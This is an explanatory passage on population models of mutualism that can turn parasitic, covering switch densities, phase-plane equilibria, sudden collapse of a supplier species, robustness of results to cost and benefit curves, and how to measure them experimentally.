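A farmer deciding whether to introduce a fungus to a field that lacks it needs the solo-density test, or the net-effect test if she wants an answer before plant numbers stabilize. If the field already has the fungus and she is considering adding more, she needs the marginal test. Neuhauser and Fargione match experiments to the tests in the same way. To measure the lasting effect, an experimenter grows the plant with and without the fungus until both treatments stop changing. To measure the marginal effect, she lets the plant and fungus reach equilibrium together, adds some fungus, and records whether the plant's growth rises or falls.

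Using the wrong test can lead to bad management decisions. At the coexistence point of the running example, each population's marginal effect on the other is negative. If a manager therefore eradicated population 2, population 1 would fall from 70 to 30. If he instead held population 2 at about 8.5, population 1 would rise to about 86. The opposite mistake is to conclude that population 1 needs still more partners because it is more than twice as large as it would be alone.

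The marginal test applies only to small changes. With M₁ at 30 and one partner present, the marginal effect is positive, but adding 29 more partners would lower the net effect. For a change of that size, the manager has to compare the net effects before and after.

The experimenter also has to be able to hold the partner's density at its new level. If he adds a few partners at a stable equilibrium and then leaves the populations alone, both return to their earlier densities, and any harm or benefit is temporary.

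## Working out where the two populations end up

A switch density applies when the partner population is held at a fixed size. Left alone, both populations change, and each affects the other's growth. Ecologists track them on a *phase plane*, a graph with the density of population 1 on the horizontal axis and the density of population 2 on the vertical axis. Each point is a pair of densities, and the growth equations give the direction in which that pair moves. To find where the populations end up, an ecologist draws the lines on which one population stops changing, marks where the two populations' lines cross, tests which crossings are stable, and finds the boundaries between starting points that lead to different outcomes.

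### Drawing the nullclines

A population's nullcline is the line of density pairs at which it neither grows nor shrinks. For population 1 in the two-way running example, it consists of the points where the bracket in the growth equation equals zero. At most values of M₂ there are two such points, and M₁ grows only between them:

| M₂ | M₁ grows if it lies between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 30 |
| 1 | 0 and 75.9 |
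| 5 | 0.9 and 85.4 |
| 30 | 7.0 and 82.1 |
| 60 | 16.0 and 73.4 |
| 90 | 29.6 and 59.9 |
| above 101.5 | no density |

On the graph these points form a lobe that leans towards the M₂ axis. M₁ grows inside the lobe and shrinks outside it. It shrinks to the right of the lobe because it is too crowded, and to the left because it is so scarce that each unit loses more to its partners than it gains from them and from its own growth. The lobe's top is at M₂ of about 101.5 and M₁ of about 45. With more partners than that, population 1 shrinks at any density.

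Hale and Valdovinos attribute this lobe to costs that outgrow benefits when the partner is abundant. In saturating models without this cost, the nullclines keep rising, so a facultative population can always settle at a higher density when it has more partners.

Both populations have the same parameters, so the nullcline of M₂ is the nullcline of M₁ with the two axes swapped.

### The six equilibria

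The populations can both stand still only where the two nullclines cross, or on an axis, where one species is absent. With these parameters there are six such points:

| M₁ | M₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unstable |
| 0 | 30 | stable |
| 25.6 | 83.2 | saddle |
| 69.8 | 69.8 | stable |
| 83.2 | 25.6 | saddle |
| 30 | 0 | stable |

Holland and DeAngelis found the same six types in the same order. They note that other parameter values can add equilibria without changing the basic pattern.

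To classify an equilibrium, an ecologist asks what happens after a small disturbance. Each population's rate of change responds to a little more of itself and a little more of its partner, which gives four numbers, arranged in a table that mathematicians call the Jacobian matrix. At the coexistence point they are

| | one more unit of M₁ | one more unit of M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| change in dM₁/dt | −0.50 | −0.20 |
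| change in dM₂/dt | −0.20 | −0.50 |

The *trace* is the sum of the two entries on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, here −1.0. The *determinant* is the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two, here about 0.21. A negative trace with a positive determinant means that small disturbances die away. If both populations increase by the same amount, the excess fades at a rate of 0.70 per unit of time. If one increases and the other decreases by the same amount, the imbalance fades at a rate of 0.30.

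At the point (25.6, 83.2), the determinant is about −0.33. A negative determinant means the point is a *saddle*, which attracts the populations along one direction and repels them along another. M₁'s response to its own density there is positive, at 0.38. Adding one unit of M₁ spreads the losses more thinly, so M₁ grows further, and removing one unit starts a decline.

When M₁ is at 30 and M₂ is very rare, M₂ has a per-capita growth rate of −19.1, so (30, 0) is stable. At the origin, both species can grow at a rate of 0.3, so small populations move away from it.

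The order of equilibria along a nullcline can also reveal a missing one. Mian and colleagues prove that saddles alternate with other equilibria along a nullcline if each nullcline is a single continuous curve and the two cross, rather than just touch, wherever they meet. Along the nullcline of M₁, starting from (30, 0), the equilibria are a stable point, a saddle, a stable point and a saddle. Two stable points in a row would have meant that there was a missing saddle between them.

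### Following three starting points

Starting from (30, 30), both populations grow at a per-capita rate of about 0.4 at first and come within one unit of 69.8 after about seven units of time.

At (5, 60), population 1 is far outside its lobe, because with 60 partners it needs a density of at least 16 to grow. Its per-capita growth rate is −1.4 and soon falls much further, as fewer individuals supply a growing number of partners. M₁ falls almost to zero within one unit of time. M₂ meanwhile rises from 60 to about 66, then falls to its solo density of 30 over roughly the next ten units because population 2 has lost the benefit of its partner. This overexploitation leaves M₂ at less than half the density it would have had at coexistence.

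From a start at (10, 30), population 1 is inside its lobe and grows to about 11. But M₂ grows faster, passes 45 within one unit of time, and pushes M₁ out of the lobe. M₁ then declines to extinction, so growth in both populations at the start does not guarantee coexistence.

The boundary between the two outcomes is a *separatrix*, a line that runs from the origin through the saddle. One can locate it by running the equations backwards in time from a point beside the saddle. The separatrix passes through M₁ = 13.8 when M₂ = 30 and through M₁ = 21.3 when M₂ = 60. Population 1 survives only if the starting point is to the right of this line. A second separatrix, the mirror image of the first, runs through the other saddle and sets the corresponding condition for population 2 to survive.

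The two lines divide the phase plane into three basins of attraction. If the populations start in the large central basin, they coexist. If they start in the basin along the M₂ axis, M₁ dies out, and if they start in the basin along the M₁ axis, M₂ dies out. The parameters are the same in all three basins, which supports Holland and DeAngelis's 2009 claim that densities alone could determine the outcome of an interaction.

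Hale and Valdovinos usefully simplify the boundary to a threshold in the ratio of consumers to the species they consume. In the running example, however, the critical ratio changes with density. Population 1 can survive with up to 2.2 partners per unit when M₂ starts at 30, and with up to 3.2 when M₂ starts at 83.

### Why a newcomer fails

Suppose species 2 is at its solo density of 30 and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. Their per-capita growth rate is about −19, so they vanish almost at once. Species 1 would need to arrive at a density of 13.8, nearly half its own solo density, to establish itself. If both species are scarce and arrive together in equal numbers, they grow to coexistence.

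Taken literally, this would mean that a mutualism between two facultative species could never begin with one joining the other a few individuals at a time. This is one of the example's less believable results, and it depends heavily on e₁, the density of M₁ at which each partner consumes at half its maximum rate. Holland and DeAngelis set e₁ to 0.3, so 30 partners keep consuming at a high rate even when there is hardly anything left to consume. If e₁ were above about 6.7, a rare newcomer would lose little enough to grow.

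### One-way exchange

If the exchange is one-way, with M₁ a plant and M₂ its pollinator, the plant keeps its lobe-shaped nullcline. The pollinator's nullcline becomes

M₂ = [r₂ + c₂a₂₁M₁/(h₁ + M₁)]/d₂

which rises steeply from 30 and then runs almost flat just below 90. With so little variation, the density at which the pollinator settles hardly depends on the number of plants, as long as there are more than a few.

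The nullclines now cross at a stable coexistence point, (60.1, 89.7), and at a saddle, (29.2, 89.4). With the origin and the two single-species equilibria, there are five equilibria in total. The plant-only equilibrium has changed from stable to unstable. A few pollinators introduced among 30 plants grow at a per-capita rate of 0.89, and the two populations reach coexistence. A few plants introduced among 30 pollinators still die out. Only two basins of attraction remain, one for coexistence and one for the loss of the plant.

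Holland and DeAngelis conclude that a wider range of starting densities leads to coexistence in one-way exchange, because only one of the two separatrices remains. The remaining danger is slightly greater, however, because a consumer that gives up no resources grows faster and to a higher density. With M₂ at 60, population 1 needs a density of about 23.7 to survive, up from 21.3 in the two-way case.

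### Raising the consumer's own growth rate

If pollinators found more food on other plants, their growth rate without this partner, r₂, would be higher. Each increase of 0.01 in r₂ raises the consumer's density without the partner by one unit and lifts its nearly flat nullcline by the same amount. The table shows what happens to M₁ as the nullcline moves up through the lobe.

| r₂ | Stable M₁ | Stable M₂ | M₁ at the saddle |
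|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60.1 | 89.7 | 29.2 |
| 0.35 | 56.4 | 94.7 | 32.9 |
| 0.40 | 50.9 | 99.6 | 38.5 |
| 0.41 | 49.0 | 100.6 | 40.4 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 42 | none |

As r₂ rises, the stable point and the saddle meet and disappear at the collapse point, r₂ = 0.419, with M₁ near 45. Just below this value, M₁ is still about one and a half times as dense as it would be alone, so its partner passes both the solo-density and the net-effect tests. Just above it, the two populations cannot coexist, so the supplier, M₁, dies out and the consumer falls from about 100 to 42. Lowering r₂ slightly afterwards does not bring M₁ back.

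The supplier's density gives no obvious warning. It falls by less than a fifth between r₂ = 0.30 and 0.41, and never comes near 30. The distance to the saddle is more informative. At r₂ = 0.30, population 1 would have to suffer a sudden loss of about half to pass the saddle, but at 0.41 a loss of 18 percent is enough.

A system just past the collapse point can also look healthy for a long time. If r₂ rises from 0.40 to 0.42, M₁ drifts down from 51 and then almost stops, because the two nullclines come close without crossing near M₁ = 45, and both populations change very slowly there. After 200 units of time, M₁ is still about 43, but it is gone about 45 units later. With r₂ at 0.43, the whole decline takes only about 50 units.

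Other changes can cause the same collapse. If r₂ stays at 0.30 but each consumer draws about 13 percent more from the supplier, the lobe shrinks until its top falls below the consumer's nullcline.

### When collapse comes without stable parasitism

In the table, M₁ goes from mutualism to extinction without passing through a stable state in which it does worse than it would alone. Whether such a state exists depends mainly on two parameters, as an approximation shows.

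When both densities are well above the half-saturation values, the benefit to M₁ is close to its ceiling, c₁a₁₂. Each consumer draws nearly its maximum, so the consumers together reduce the growth of population 1 by q₁b₁M₂, whatever the density of M₁. Population 1 can then hold steady only if its own surplus growth covers this loss:

M₁(r₁ + c₁a₁₂ − d₁M₁) = q₁b₁M₂

The left side is a parabola. It is zero when M₁ is absent, zero again when M₁ reaches (r₁ + c₁a₁₂)/d₁, and highest halfway between, at

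M₁ = (r₁ + c₁a₁₂)/(2d₁)

A fishery with a fixed catch works the same way. The stock can sustain any catch up to its greatest surplus growth, but it disappears if the fleet keeps taking more. In this model the greatest surplus is (r₁ + c₁a₁₂)²/(4d₁), or 20.25 units of M₁ per unit of time. At a loss of 0.2 per consumer, that surplus supports about 101 consumers.

The consumer settles near (r₂ + c₂a₂₁)/d₂, because its own benefit is also close to its ceiling. Collapse therefore comes at approximately

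(r₂ + c₂a₂₁)/d₂ = (r₁ + c₁a₁₂)²/(4d₁q₁b₁)

With the running parameters this gives r₂ = 0.4125, close to the value of 0.419 from the full equations.

The lowest density at which M₁ can coexist stably with its partner is (r₁ + c₁a₁₂)/(2d₁), at the top of the parabola. Parasitism can be stable only if this density is below the solo density, r₁/d₁, which requires the benefit ceiling c₁a₁₂ to be smaller than r₁. In that case, there is a range of stable parasitism between mutualism and collapse as consumers grow more numerous. If the ceiling exceeds r₁, the supplier goes directly from mutualism to collapse.

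The running example has a ceiling of 0.6 and an r₁ of 0.3, so it belongs to the first group. Setting c₁a₁₂ to 0.1 and q₁b₁ to 0.05, with everything else unchanged, gives an example of the second. Population 1 then drops below its solo density of 30 once r₂ exceeds about 0.01. It settles at 27.5 when r₂ is 0.1 and at 22.9 when r₂ is 0.2. It collapses from a density near 20 when r₂ reaches about 0.22, so a manager would see a parasitized population long before losing it.

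The cost, q₁b₁, does not appear in this comparison. It helps determine how many consumers it takes to cause the collapse, but not whether a stage of stable parasitism comes first. The more a supplier gains from its partner relative to its own growth rate, the less likely it is to show visible harm before going extinct. Anyone who waits for the supplier to fall below its solo density before acting may therefore act too late.

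Hale and Valdovinos observe that in most of the 2010 model's dynamics, parasitism ends in collapse rather than lasting exploitation. The parameter values help explain this, since Holland and DeAngelis set the benefit ceiling to 0.6 or 0.9 in every case they plotted and never set r₁ above 0.3.

In other one-way models, such as the one in *Transitions of interaction outcomes in a uni-directional consumer-resource system* (Wang and DeAngelis, 2011), the outcome passes smoothly from one type of interaction to the next as the parameters change continuously. The paper divides the possible parameter values into four regions: mutualism, commensalism (one species gains and the other is unaffected), parasitism, and amensalism (one species loses and the other is unaffected). One-way exchange can produce either smooth change or sudden collapse, since the two examples above differ only in the sizes of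 a benefit and a cost.

In *A mutualism-parasitism system modeling host and parasite with mutualism at low density*, Wang and DeAngelis (2012) combined the standard cooperative equations, in which benefits have no limit, with the standard predator–prey equations, so that the parasite helps its host when scarce and harms it when abundant. They found that this harm makes the system more stable than the cooperative equations alone. In the standard predator–prey equations, a predator's growth falls in proportion to its prey, which eases the pressure on a declining prey population. The consumer in the running example, however, gets almost its full benefit until M₁ is nearly gone, so its numbers stay high through most of the supplier's decline.

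### Obligate partners

An obligate species that overexploits its partner drives that partner extinct and then goes extinct itself. In a one-way exchange, this can happen only to the consumer, M₂. Holland and DeAngelis expect overexploitation by obligate consumers to be uncommon.

An obligate supplier cannot persist alone, so its density cannot fall below its solo density. When r₁ is zero, any positive benefit ceiling exceeds r₁, so the approximation rules out stable parasitism as judged by the solo-density test.

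Obligate pairs can also die out because partners are too few. Hale and Valdovinos find that nearly all models of mutualism with at least one obligate species have a density threshold below which this happens. The 2010 parameters mostly hide this danger because they set r to exactly zero for obligate species. With Holland and DeAngelis's benefit ceiling of 0.9, two such species recover from any equal starting densities, however small, and settle at 69.7 each. If r were −0.1 for both, they would die out from equal starting densities below about 0.05.

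Which species is declining, and why, depends on the kind of threshold. In overexploitation, the abundant species causes the scarce one to decline. Below a low-density threshold, the scarce species may be growing while the abundant one declines because it gets too little support. Hale and Valdovinos point out that saving the abundant species could then mean adding individuals of the scarce one, even though the scarce one already appears to be recovering.

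### Can the populations cycle?

Holland and DeAngelis found damped oscillations in some one-way cases, with populations that spiral in towards coexistence. Oscillations might be expected in a model built from predator–prey equations, since predators and prey often rise and fall in turn, but Holland and DeAngelis described these as very weak. In their example with a facultative supplier and an obligate consumer, one full turn of the spiral would take about 400 units of time, while a disturbance loses 44 percent of its size in a single unit, so nobody could see the oscillation in field data.

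A *limit cycle* is a repeating path that the populations never leave once they are on it. Wang and DeAngelis (2011) prove that their one-way model has no periodic orbits, which rules out limit cycles. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for another one-way system, in which a prey species can kill the eggs or larvae of its predator.

Mian and colleagues take a more general approach than analysing one set of equations. They look at how each population's density affects its own per-capita growth rate. If that effect is negative for both species at every pair of densities, or positive for both, no limit cycle can exist. They prove this by dividing both growth equations by M₁M₂, which changes the speed of movement on the phase plane but not the paths. The rescaled flow either shrinks areas everywhere or expands them everywhere. A closed loop is therefore impossible, because the flow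 would have to keep the area inside it constant.

The 2010 equations do not meet this condition, because the effect of M₁ on its own growth can be negative or positive. Mian and colleagues' result therefore does not determine whether these equations can cycle.

For the one-way running example, a short argument rules out cycles. On a cycle, M₂ could switch between growth and decline only on its own nullcline, which never lies below 30, so M₂ would stay at 30 or more. M₁ could then not make that switch below 7, so it would stay at 7 or more. With that much M₁, the nullcline of M₂ lies above 87, and repeating the step confines M₂ to between 89 and 90. At those densities M₁ always grows as it passes 45, so it could never fall back through that value, and the whole cycle would have to lie on one side of it. A cycle must also surround a non-saddle equilibrium, and the only candidate has M₁ at 60,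 so the cycle would lie above 45. Both self-effects are negative there, so the criterion of Mian and colleagues applies and excludes the cycle.

Cycles do appear in other models of mutualism that turns to parasitism. Mian and colleagues give this one as an example:

dM₁/dt = M₁[13.69 − 0.25(M₂ − 4)² − 0.36M₁]

dM₂/dt = M₂[−9 − 0.04(M₂ − 16)² + M₁]

Additional M₂ helps M₁ until M₂ reaches a density of 4 and harms it after that, while M₁ always helps M₂. Below a density of 16, M₂ also grows faster per head as it becomes more numerous. This self-reinforcement outweighs the crowding of M₁, so the only equilibrium with both species present, near (10.3, 10.3), is unstable. Mian and colleagues ran simulations from (2, 6) and (7, 10), and both converged on the same cycle, the first from outside it and the second from inside. During the cycle, the two species help each other for a time, and then M₂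 exploits M₁.

In *Stability analysis of mutualistic-parasitic coupled system*, Gao, Yang and colleagues report cycles in a host–parasite model with a parameter for how strongly the parasite promotes its host. When the parameter is zero, the model reduces to a classical predator–prey model. Raising it can turn steady coexistence into a stable limit cycle, although one might expect a stronger mutualistic effect to make the populations steadier.

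Mian and colleagues know of three settings in which a mutualism model cycles, and in all three a species' effect on its own growth changes sign. They do not claim that cycles always require this change. They also know of no field evidence for sustained cycles driven by mutualism, although few surveys have tracked mutualists closely and long enough to find them.

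## Checking whether the result depends on the chosen curves

The running example assumes that benefits level off, that each supplier loses more as suppliers become scarce, and that the rates of exchange never change. To find out which results depend on which assumption, a modeler changes one assumption at a time and keeps everything else as close to the original as possible. The modeler then checks whether the partner's marginal and net effects still turn negative as partners multiply when the supplier's density is fixed, and whether the supplier can still collapse suddenly when both populations are free to change.

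The figures for comparison come from the one-way example. With 30 units of the supplier, M₁, the marginal effect turns negative at 4.9 partners and the net effect at 90.6. The supplier collapses when the consumer's own growth rate, r₂, reaches 0.419.

### Straight-line costs

In the original equation each unit of M₁ loses q₁b₁M₂/(e₁ + M₁). This cost rises in a straight line with M₂, but it also rises as M₁ falls. Suppose the cost is simply kM₂, as in Neuhauser and Fargione's plant–fungus model, with k set to 0.0066 so that nothing changes when M₁ is 30. The two switch densities are still 4.9 and 90.6, and they now apply at every density of M₁. The sudden collapse disappears:

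| r₂ | Stable M₁, original cost | Stable M₁, straight-line cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 60.1 | 30.8 |
| 0.40 | 50.9 | 24.3 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 17.9 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 6.0 |

With a linear cost, M₁ falls below 30, its density when alone, and persists there with a parasite. It goes extinct only when r₂ reaches about 1.36.

The two versions differ in how much consumers take from a scarce supplier. When M₁ falls from 30 to 3, each consumer's take drops only from 0.198 to 0.182 per unit of time in the original. With the straight-line cost, it drops to 0.020, and the loss per supplier stays the same. Hale and Valdovinos contrast the Holland–DeAngelis model, where parasitism mostly ends in extinction, with others where exploitation can last. The benefit ceiling partly explains the extinction, as the collapse condition showed, but collapse also requires that each consumer's take hardly falls as suppliers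 become scarce.

The parameter e₁, the supplier density at which each consumer takes half its maximum, covers the cases in between. With the running parameters, M₁ collapses from a density of roughly

(r₁ + c₁a₁₂)/(2d₁) − e₁/2

which is 45 when e₁ is 0.3. If e₁ is above about 30, that density is below the solo density, so a stage of stable parasitism comes before the collapse. If e₁ is above about 90, there is no sudden collapse at all. An ecologist who can measure only one more thing about a pair of species should therefore find out how much each consumer takes when the supplier is scarce.

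### Effects that rise and then fall

Hernandez and Barradas tried four formulas for Hernandez's sign-changing coefficient: a straight line, a parabola, an exponential decline, and a ratio that levels off. All four gave hump-shaped nullclines, whereas coefficients that never changed sign did not. So the switch from mutualism to parasitism does not depend on the exact formula, although Hernandez and Barradas chose each one because it changes sign.

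The model with the straight-line coefficient can be solved by hand. Hernandez and Barradas plot it with a solo density of 3 for both species and a coefficient of 4 − *N*, where *N* is the partner's density. Both species are at 3.79 at one equilibrium, where each is a mutualist by the solo-density test, but this equilibrium is a saddle. If either species gets slightly ahead, the imbalance grows until they reach a stable state with that species at 4.56 and the other at 0.44. The scarce species survives at about 15 percent of its solo density because, in this model too, the harm to each individual does not increase as its species becomes rarer.

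Raising both species' solo densities makes the scarce species scarcer. Its density falls without a jump, to 0.21 when both solo densities are 4 and to zero when they are 5. Hernandez and Barradas did find sudden jumps with the coefficient that levels off. They conclude that two facultative species should coexist in poor environments, and that one will probably exclude the other in good ones.

In the two-way version of the running example, each species can shut out a few newcomers of the other, yet the two coexist stably if both start out numerous. This feature does not carry over to the model that Hernandez and Barradas analyse in detail, where stable coexistence is impossible when each species at its solo density can shut out the other.

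A model that Zhang published in 2003 describes two species at the same level of the food chain that help each other when scarce and compete when abundant. In the form that Hale and Valdovinos give, with M₁ and M₂ for the densities, it is

dM₁/dt = R₁M₁[c₁ − M₁ − a₁(M₂ − b₁)²]

with a matching equation for M₂. The marginal effect of M₂ turns negative at b₁ and the net effect at 2b₁. Multiplying out the square gives a solo density of c₁ − a₁b₁² and a contribution from the partner of (2a₁b₁ − a₁M₂)M₂. That is Hernandez's model with the straight-line coefficient, written in different letters. The two therefore cannot count as independent evidence that the switch is robust.

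Hale and Valdovinos report that Zhang's model can produce mutualism, exclusion, or coexistence in which the species that starts out ahead dominates. They object that nobody can tell which outcomes matter in nature, because the parameters have no stated biological meaning. They also list the model among those that can oscillate without damping. The equation they print cannot do this, because each species always slows its own growth, which rules out cycles by the Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test for two-species models.

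### Costs that level off, and crowding that accelerates

A ceiling on the cost can stop the net effect from turning negative even though the marginal effect still does. If each unit of M₁ loses 0.5M₂/(50 + M₂), the cost stays below 0.5, while the benefit approaches 0.6. The marginal effect turns negative at about 4.3 partners. Beyond that point the net effect declines towards 0.1 but stays positive, so M₁ always settles above its solo density and cannot collapse.

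Some costs barely depend on the partner's density. Hale and Valdovinos suggest treating the cost of building flowers or fruit as a fixed reduction in the benefit. Neither partner's effect on the other then turns negative, as long as some benefit remains. There is also no switch to parasitism if benefit and cost both rise in a straight line, because the one with the steeper line is larger at every density.

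The self-limitation term, d₁M₁, is also an assumption. Hale and Valdovinos describe work by Moore and colleagues in which each increase in density slows growth more than the last, a pattern they associate with sedentary organisms such as flowering plants. If self-limitation instead rises with the square of M₁, scaled to keep the solo density at 30, the switch densities at a given M₁ do not change, because d₁ does not appear in their formulas. However, the supplier can support only about 90 consumers instead of 101, and it collapses from a density near 30 instead of 45. Stable parasitism becomes possible whenever the benefit ceiling is less than twice r₁, rather than only when it is less than r₁. The warning that a supplier may show no visible harm before it collapses therefore applies less strongly to species with this kind of crowding.

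In almost all the models they review, Hale and Valdovinos find stable coexistence at high density, along with low-density thresholds for obligate species. Extinction caused by an overabundant partner is much less general and appears where the costs are nonlinear. Later models of leafcutter ants and of mycorrhizal plants started from Holland and DeAngelis's approach but predicted only the simpler outcomes. However, the number of models that predict overexploitation is weak evidence of how common it is in nature, because a model without a cost term cannot produce it. Lara and Rebaza (2012), in *Dynamics of transitions in population interactions*, also found that the number and stability of equilibria change with the functional response.

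### Giving the resource its own equation

Because Revilla objected to letting a population's density stand in for the resource it supplies, his own derivation starts with the resource. Suppose population 2 releases food into the environment and population 1 eats it. If *F* is the amount of food present, then

d*F*/dt = αM₂ − ω*F* − β*F*M₁

Each unit of M₂ produces food at rate α, uneaten food decays at rate ω, and each unit of M₁ eats a share of the food at rate β. The food gives each unit of M₁ extra growth of σβ*F*, where σ is the growth gained per unit of food eaten.

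The next step separates two time scales, as in his pollination model. A fruit lasts a few weeks, while a tree lives for years, so the modeler can set d*F*/dt to zero. This gives *F* = αM₂/(ω + βM₁), and the benefit to each unit of M₁ becomes

σβαM₂/(ω + βM₁)

The food has dropped out, and only the two densities remain.

Revilla tested the shortcut by simulating the full equations, which track *F* separately, and the shortened ones from the same starting points. Both versions reached the same equilibria because d*F*/dt is zero at any equilibrium. The paths towards equilibrium were also very similar, although in a few runs the food varied as much as the populations did. The shortcut works for hummingbirds and flowers but fails for adult mayflies, which live no longer than the flowers do.

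In this derivation the benefit falls as M₁ grows, because more consumers share the same food. Revilla assumes that eating the food does the provider no harm, so more partners always help. The switch to parasitism and the overexploitation therefore both disappear, but the model still has the threshold below which obligate partners die out.

Adding a cost does not automatically bring the switch back. If the provider pays to produce the food, it pays the same amount whether one consumer eats it or a thousand do. If it pays for each item used, the pollination version of the model shows what happens. There each plant has αM₂/(ω/β + M₂) flowers visited per day. If each visited flower adds σ to the plant's growth and costs it *q*, the net effect is

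(σ − *q*)αM₂/(ω/β + M₂)

which has the same sign at every pollinator density. The rate at which the plant makes flowers limits the benefit and the cost alike. A switch density exists only if the benefit runs out before the cost does, so the two must have different limits.

This helps explain why Holland and DeAngelis thought fruit-eating animals were unlikely to drive a plant extinct. Animals cannot eat more fruit than the plants grow, and a plant does not die because animals have eaten all its fruit. The cost term in Holland and DeAngelis's model has no such limit. It is easier to defend for a fungus that draws sugar from living roots, provided the plant cannot restrict the flow.

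Revilla also considers consumers that reduce flower production, so that with M₂ pollinators each plant makes only α/(1 + γM₂) flowers a day. The benefit then rises to a peak at √(ω/βγ) pollinators and falls. With the illustrative values ω = 0.2, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the peak is at 10 pollinators, where a plant has 0.69α flowers visited per day, compared with 0.33α at 100 pollinators. The marginal effect of adding pollinators is negative beyond the peak, although their net effect on the plant remains positive.

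### Adding more species

Most plants have several kinds of visitor that compete for the same flowers. In Revilla's version for several species, a visitor that helps a plant on its own can harm it when a better visitor is already there. Suppose eight pollinators of a good species visit a plant population, again with ω = 0.2 and β = 0.1, and each visit yields one unit of benefit. Each plant then gains 0.80α. Ten pollinators of a second species, whose visits yield half a unit, would give each plant 0.42α on their own. Together the two species give it 0.65α, because the poorer pollinators use up flowers that the better ones would have visited. This harm arises without a cost term and begins with the first pollinator of the second species.

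Martignoni and colleagues study a larger case, in which a host and its microbes invade a place that already has a native host and native microbes. The hosts compete with each other, as do the microbes, and each host may also exchange resources with the other's microbes. The hosts can live without microbes, but the microbes need a host.

For a single host with density *p* and its microbes with density *m*, the exchange changes the host's per-capita growth rate by

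Q*m*/(*p*/*d* + *m*)

where *d* is a constant that scales one biomass against the other. Q is the difference between what the host gains from the resources it receives and what it loses by supplying others. It depends on the exchange rates and not on the densities, so a microbe that helps its host when scarce also helps it when abundant. As in the pollination example with a cost per visit, the benefit and the cost rise and level off together. The loss per host has a ceiling too, so a parasitic microbe cannot drive its host extinct if that ceiling is below the host's own growth rate.

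With all four populations present, competition makes densities matter again. If the native and invading pairs share no partners and compete strongly, one pair excludes the other, and an initial advantage in numbers can determine which pair survives. If they share partners, an invading host that gives little can live on microbes that the native host supports. It can then displace the native host and its microbes, leaving a community with less total biomass than the original because the invader has lost the benefit of the native host's support.

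An invading microbe that gives less than the native microbe can also replace it on the native host and remain there after the invading host has disappeared. The native host may still do better with this microbe than with none, so the microbe passes the net-effect test, but the host is worse off than it was with its old partner. Because the test compares having a partner with having none, it can miss this loss when partners compete for the same place on a host.

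Martignoni and colleagues treat each microbial community as a single population with an average effect on its host. They also leave out chance events, which matter most when a newly arrived invader is still rare.

### Exchange rates that evolve

All the models so far fix how much each partner gives. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) let these amounts evolve. In their model, one plant and one fungus go through ten rounds of gathering carbon and phosphorus, trading, and growing. The plant is good at gathering carbon and the fungus at gathering phosphorus. Each needs both resources, and the scarcer one limits its growth.

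In one example, a plant and a fungus are both of size 1. The plant gathers phosphorus with 10 percent efficiency, and the fungus cannot gather carbon. Without trade, the plant collects 1 unit of carbon and 0.1 of phosphorus and grows by 0.1, while the fungus does not grow. If each gives away 45 percent of what it gathers best, the plant has 0.55 of both resources and grows by 0.55, and the fungus grows by 0.45. Giving away this carbon does not slow the plant's growth, because the plant had too little phosphorus to use it. If the plant gives away 60 percent of its carbon instead, carbon becomes its scarcer resource and its growth drops to 0.40.

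Grasso and colleagues combined 21 efficiencies for the plant with 11 for the fungus. For each of the 231 combinations, they mapped how well each partner grows under every trading strategy, including strategies that take resources from the other partner, and called the pair of maps a coupled fitness landscape. They labelled each strategy using a net-effect test, which compares growth with and without trade. Then they simulated populations whose strategies evolved for up to 2,000 generations.

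On 66 percent of the landscapes, evolution could reach stable mutualism. On 8 percent, strategies settled in an area straddling the boundary between mutualism and parasitism and kept moving across it. This often happened when one partner could gather more than 80 percent of what it needed without help. On the remaining 25 percent, no stable strategy existed, and one or both populations died out. These percentages are shares of a grid of parameter values, not estimates of how common each outcome is in nature.

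Parasitism also appeared as a temporary stage, in which one partner gained at the other's expense. Many simulations passed through this stage before ending in mutualism, and some before ending in extinction. A biologist who sampled a population during this stage would see parasitism but could not tell whether mutualism or extinction would follow.

These simulations do not test the switch density, because every plant has exactly one fungus throughout. They do show that a partner can become harmful, or harmless again, while its numbers stay the same. If a host suffers as its fungus multiplies over many generations, the cause could therefore be the fungus's numbers or the evolved exchange rates. Extinction could also occur without any prior change in numbers. When both partners evolved to take instead of give, each gained by increasing the damage it did to the other, until one or both could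 no longer grow. The model may overstate this danger, since neither partner can leave a harmful exchange. It may also overstate how stable mutualism is, since each partner's growth depends on a single other individual.

In the running model, M₁ grows less from the first unit it supplies. Suppose instead that, as with the free carbon in the example, each unit of M₁ could lose the first 0.1 per unit of time without growing any less. At M₁ = 30, the marginal switch density would rise from 4.9 to about 15, and the net switch density from 90.6 to about 106. The supplier could support about 125 consumers before collapsing, instead of 101.

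The table shows how each change affects the running example or, if the change belongs to another model, how it affects that model.

| Assumption changed | Effect on the switch | Effect on collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per supplier no longer rises as suppliers become scarce | Both switches remain | Gradual decline replaces sudden collapse |
| Cost levels off below the benefit ceiling | The marginal switch remains and the net switch disappears | The supplier can no longer collapse |
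| One coefficient changes sign (Hernandez, Zhang) | Both switches remain | Parasitism can last, and extinction can be gradual or sudden |
| Self-limitation accelerates | No change at a given supplier density | Fewer consumers cause it, but stable parasitism is more likely to come first |
| Provider makes food at a fixed rate, unharmed by consumers (Revilla) | No switch | No overexploitation, though obligate partners can die out when scarce |
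| Benefit and cost level off together (Martignoni and colleagues) | No switch within one pair | With four populations, competitors can displace a host |
| Supplier gives from a surplus first | Both switches come at higher partner densities | Takes more consumers |
| Exchange rates evolve (Grasso and colleagues) | The sign can change while numbers stay the same | Extinction can follow from escalating mutual harm |

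## Measuring benefit and cost at different densities

The shapes of the benefit and cost curves determine whether a partner's growing numbers cause a sudden collapse, a slow decline or no harm. To find those shapes for a real pair of species, an experimenter has to vary the partner's density and keep everything else the same. Becks, Gaedke and Klauschies (2025) argue in *Emergent feedback between symbiosis form and population dynamics* that comparing hosts with and without a partner is often not enough, because costs and benefits change with density.

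### What a sound test needs

The experimenter has to set the partner's density, because in nature it often changes with the environment, as it does for fungi on fertilized ground. Some crayfish, for example, carry small worms that clean them, and some of these crayfish dig burrows when water levels fall. Ames, Helms and Stoeckel (2015), in *Habitat mediates the outcome of a cleaning symbiosis*, found that worm density fell by 92 percent in laboratory burrows and that the crayfish stopped growing. We cannot tell from this result whether they stopped because they lost most of their worms or because they were living underground.

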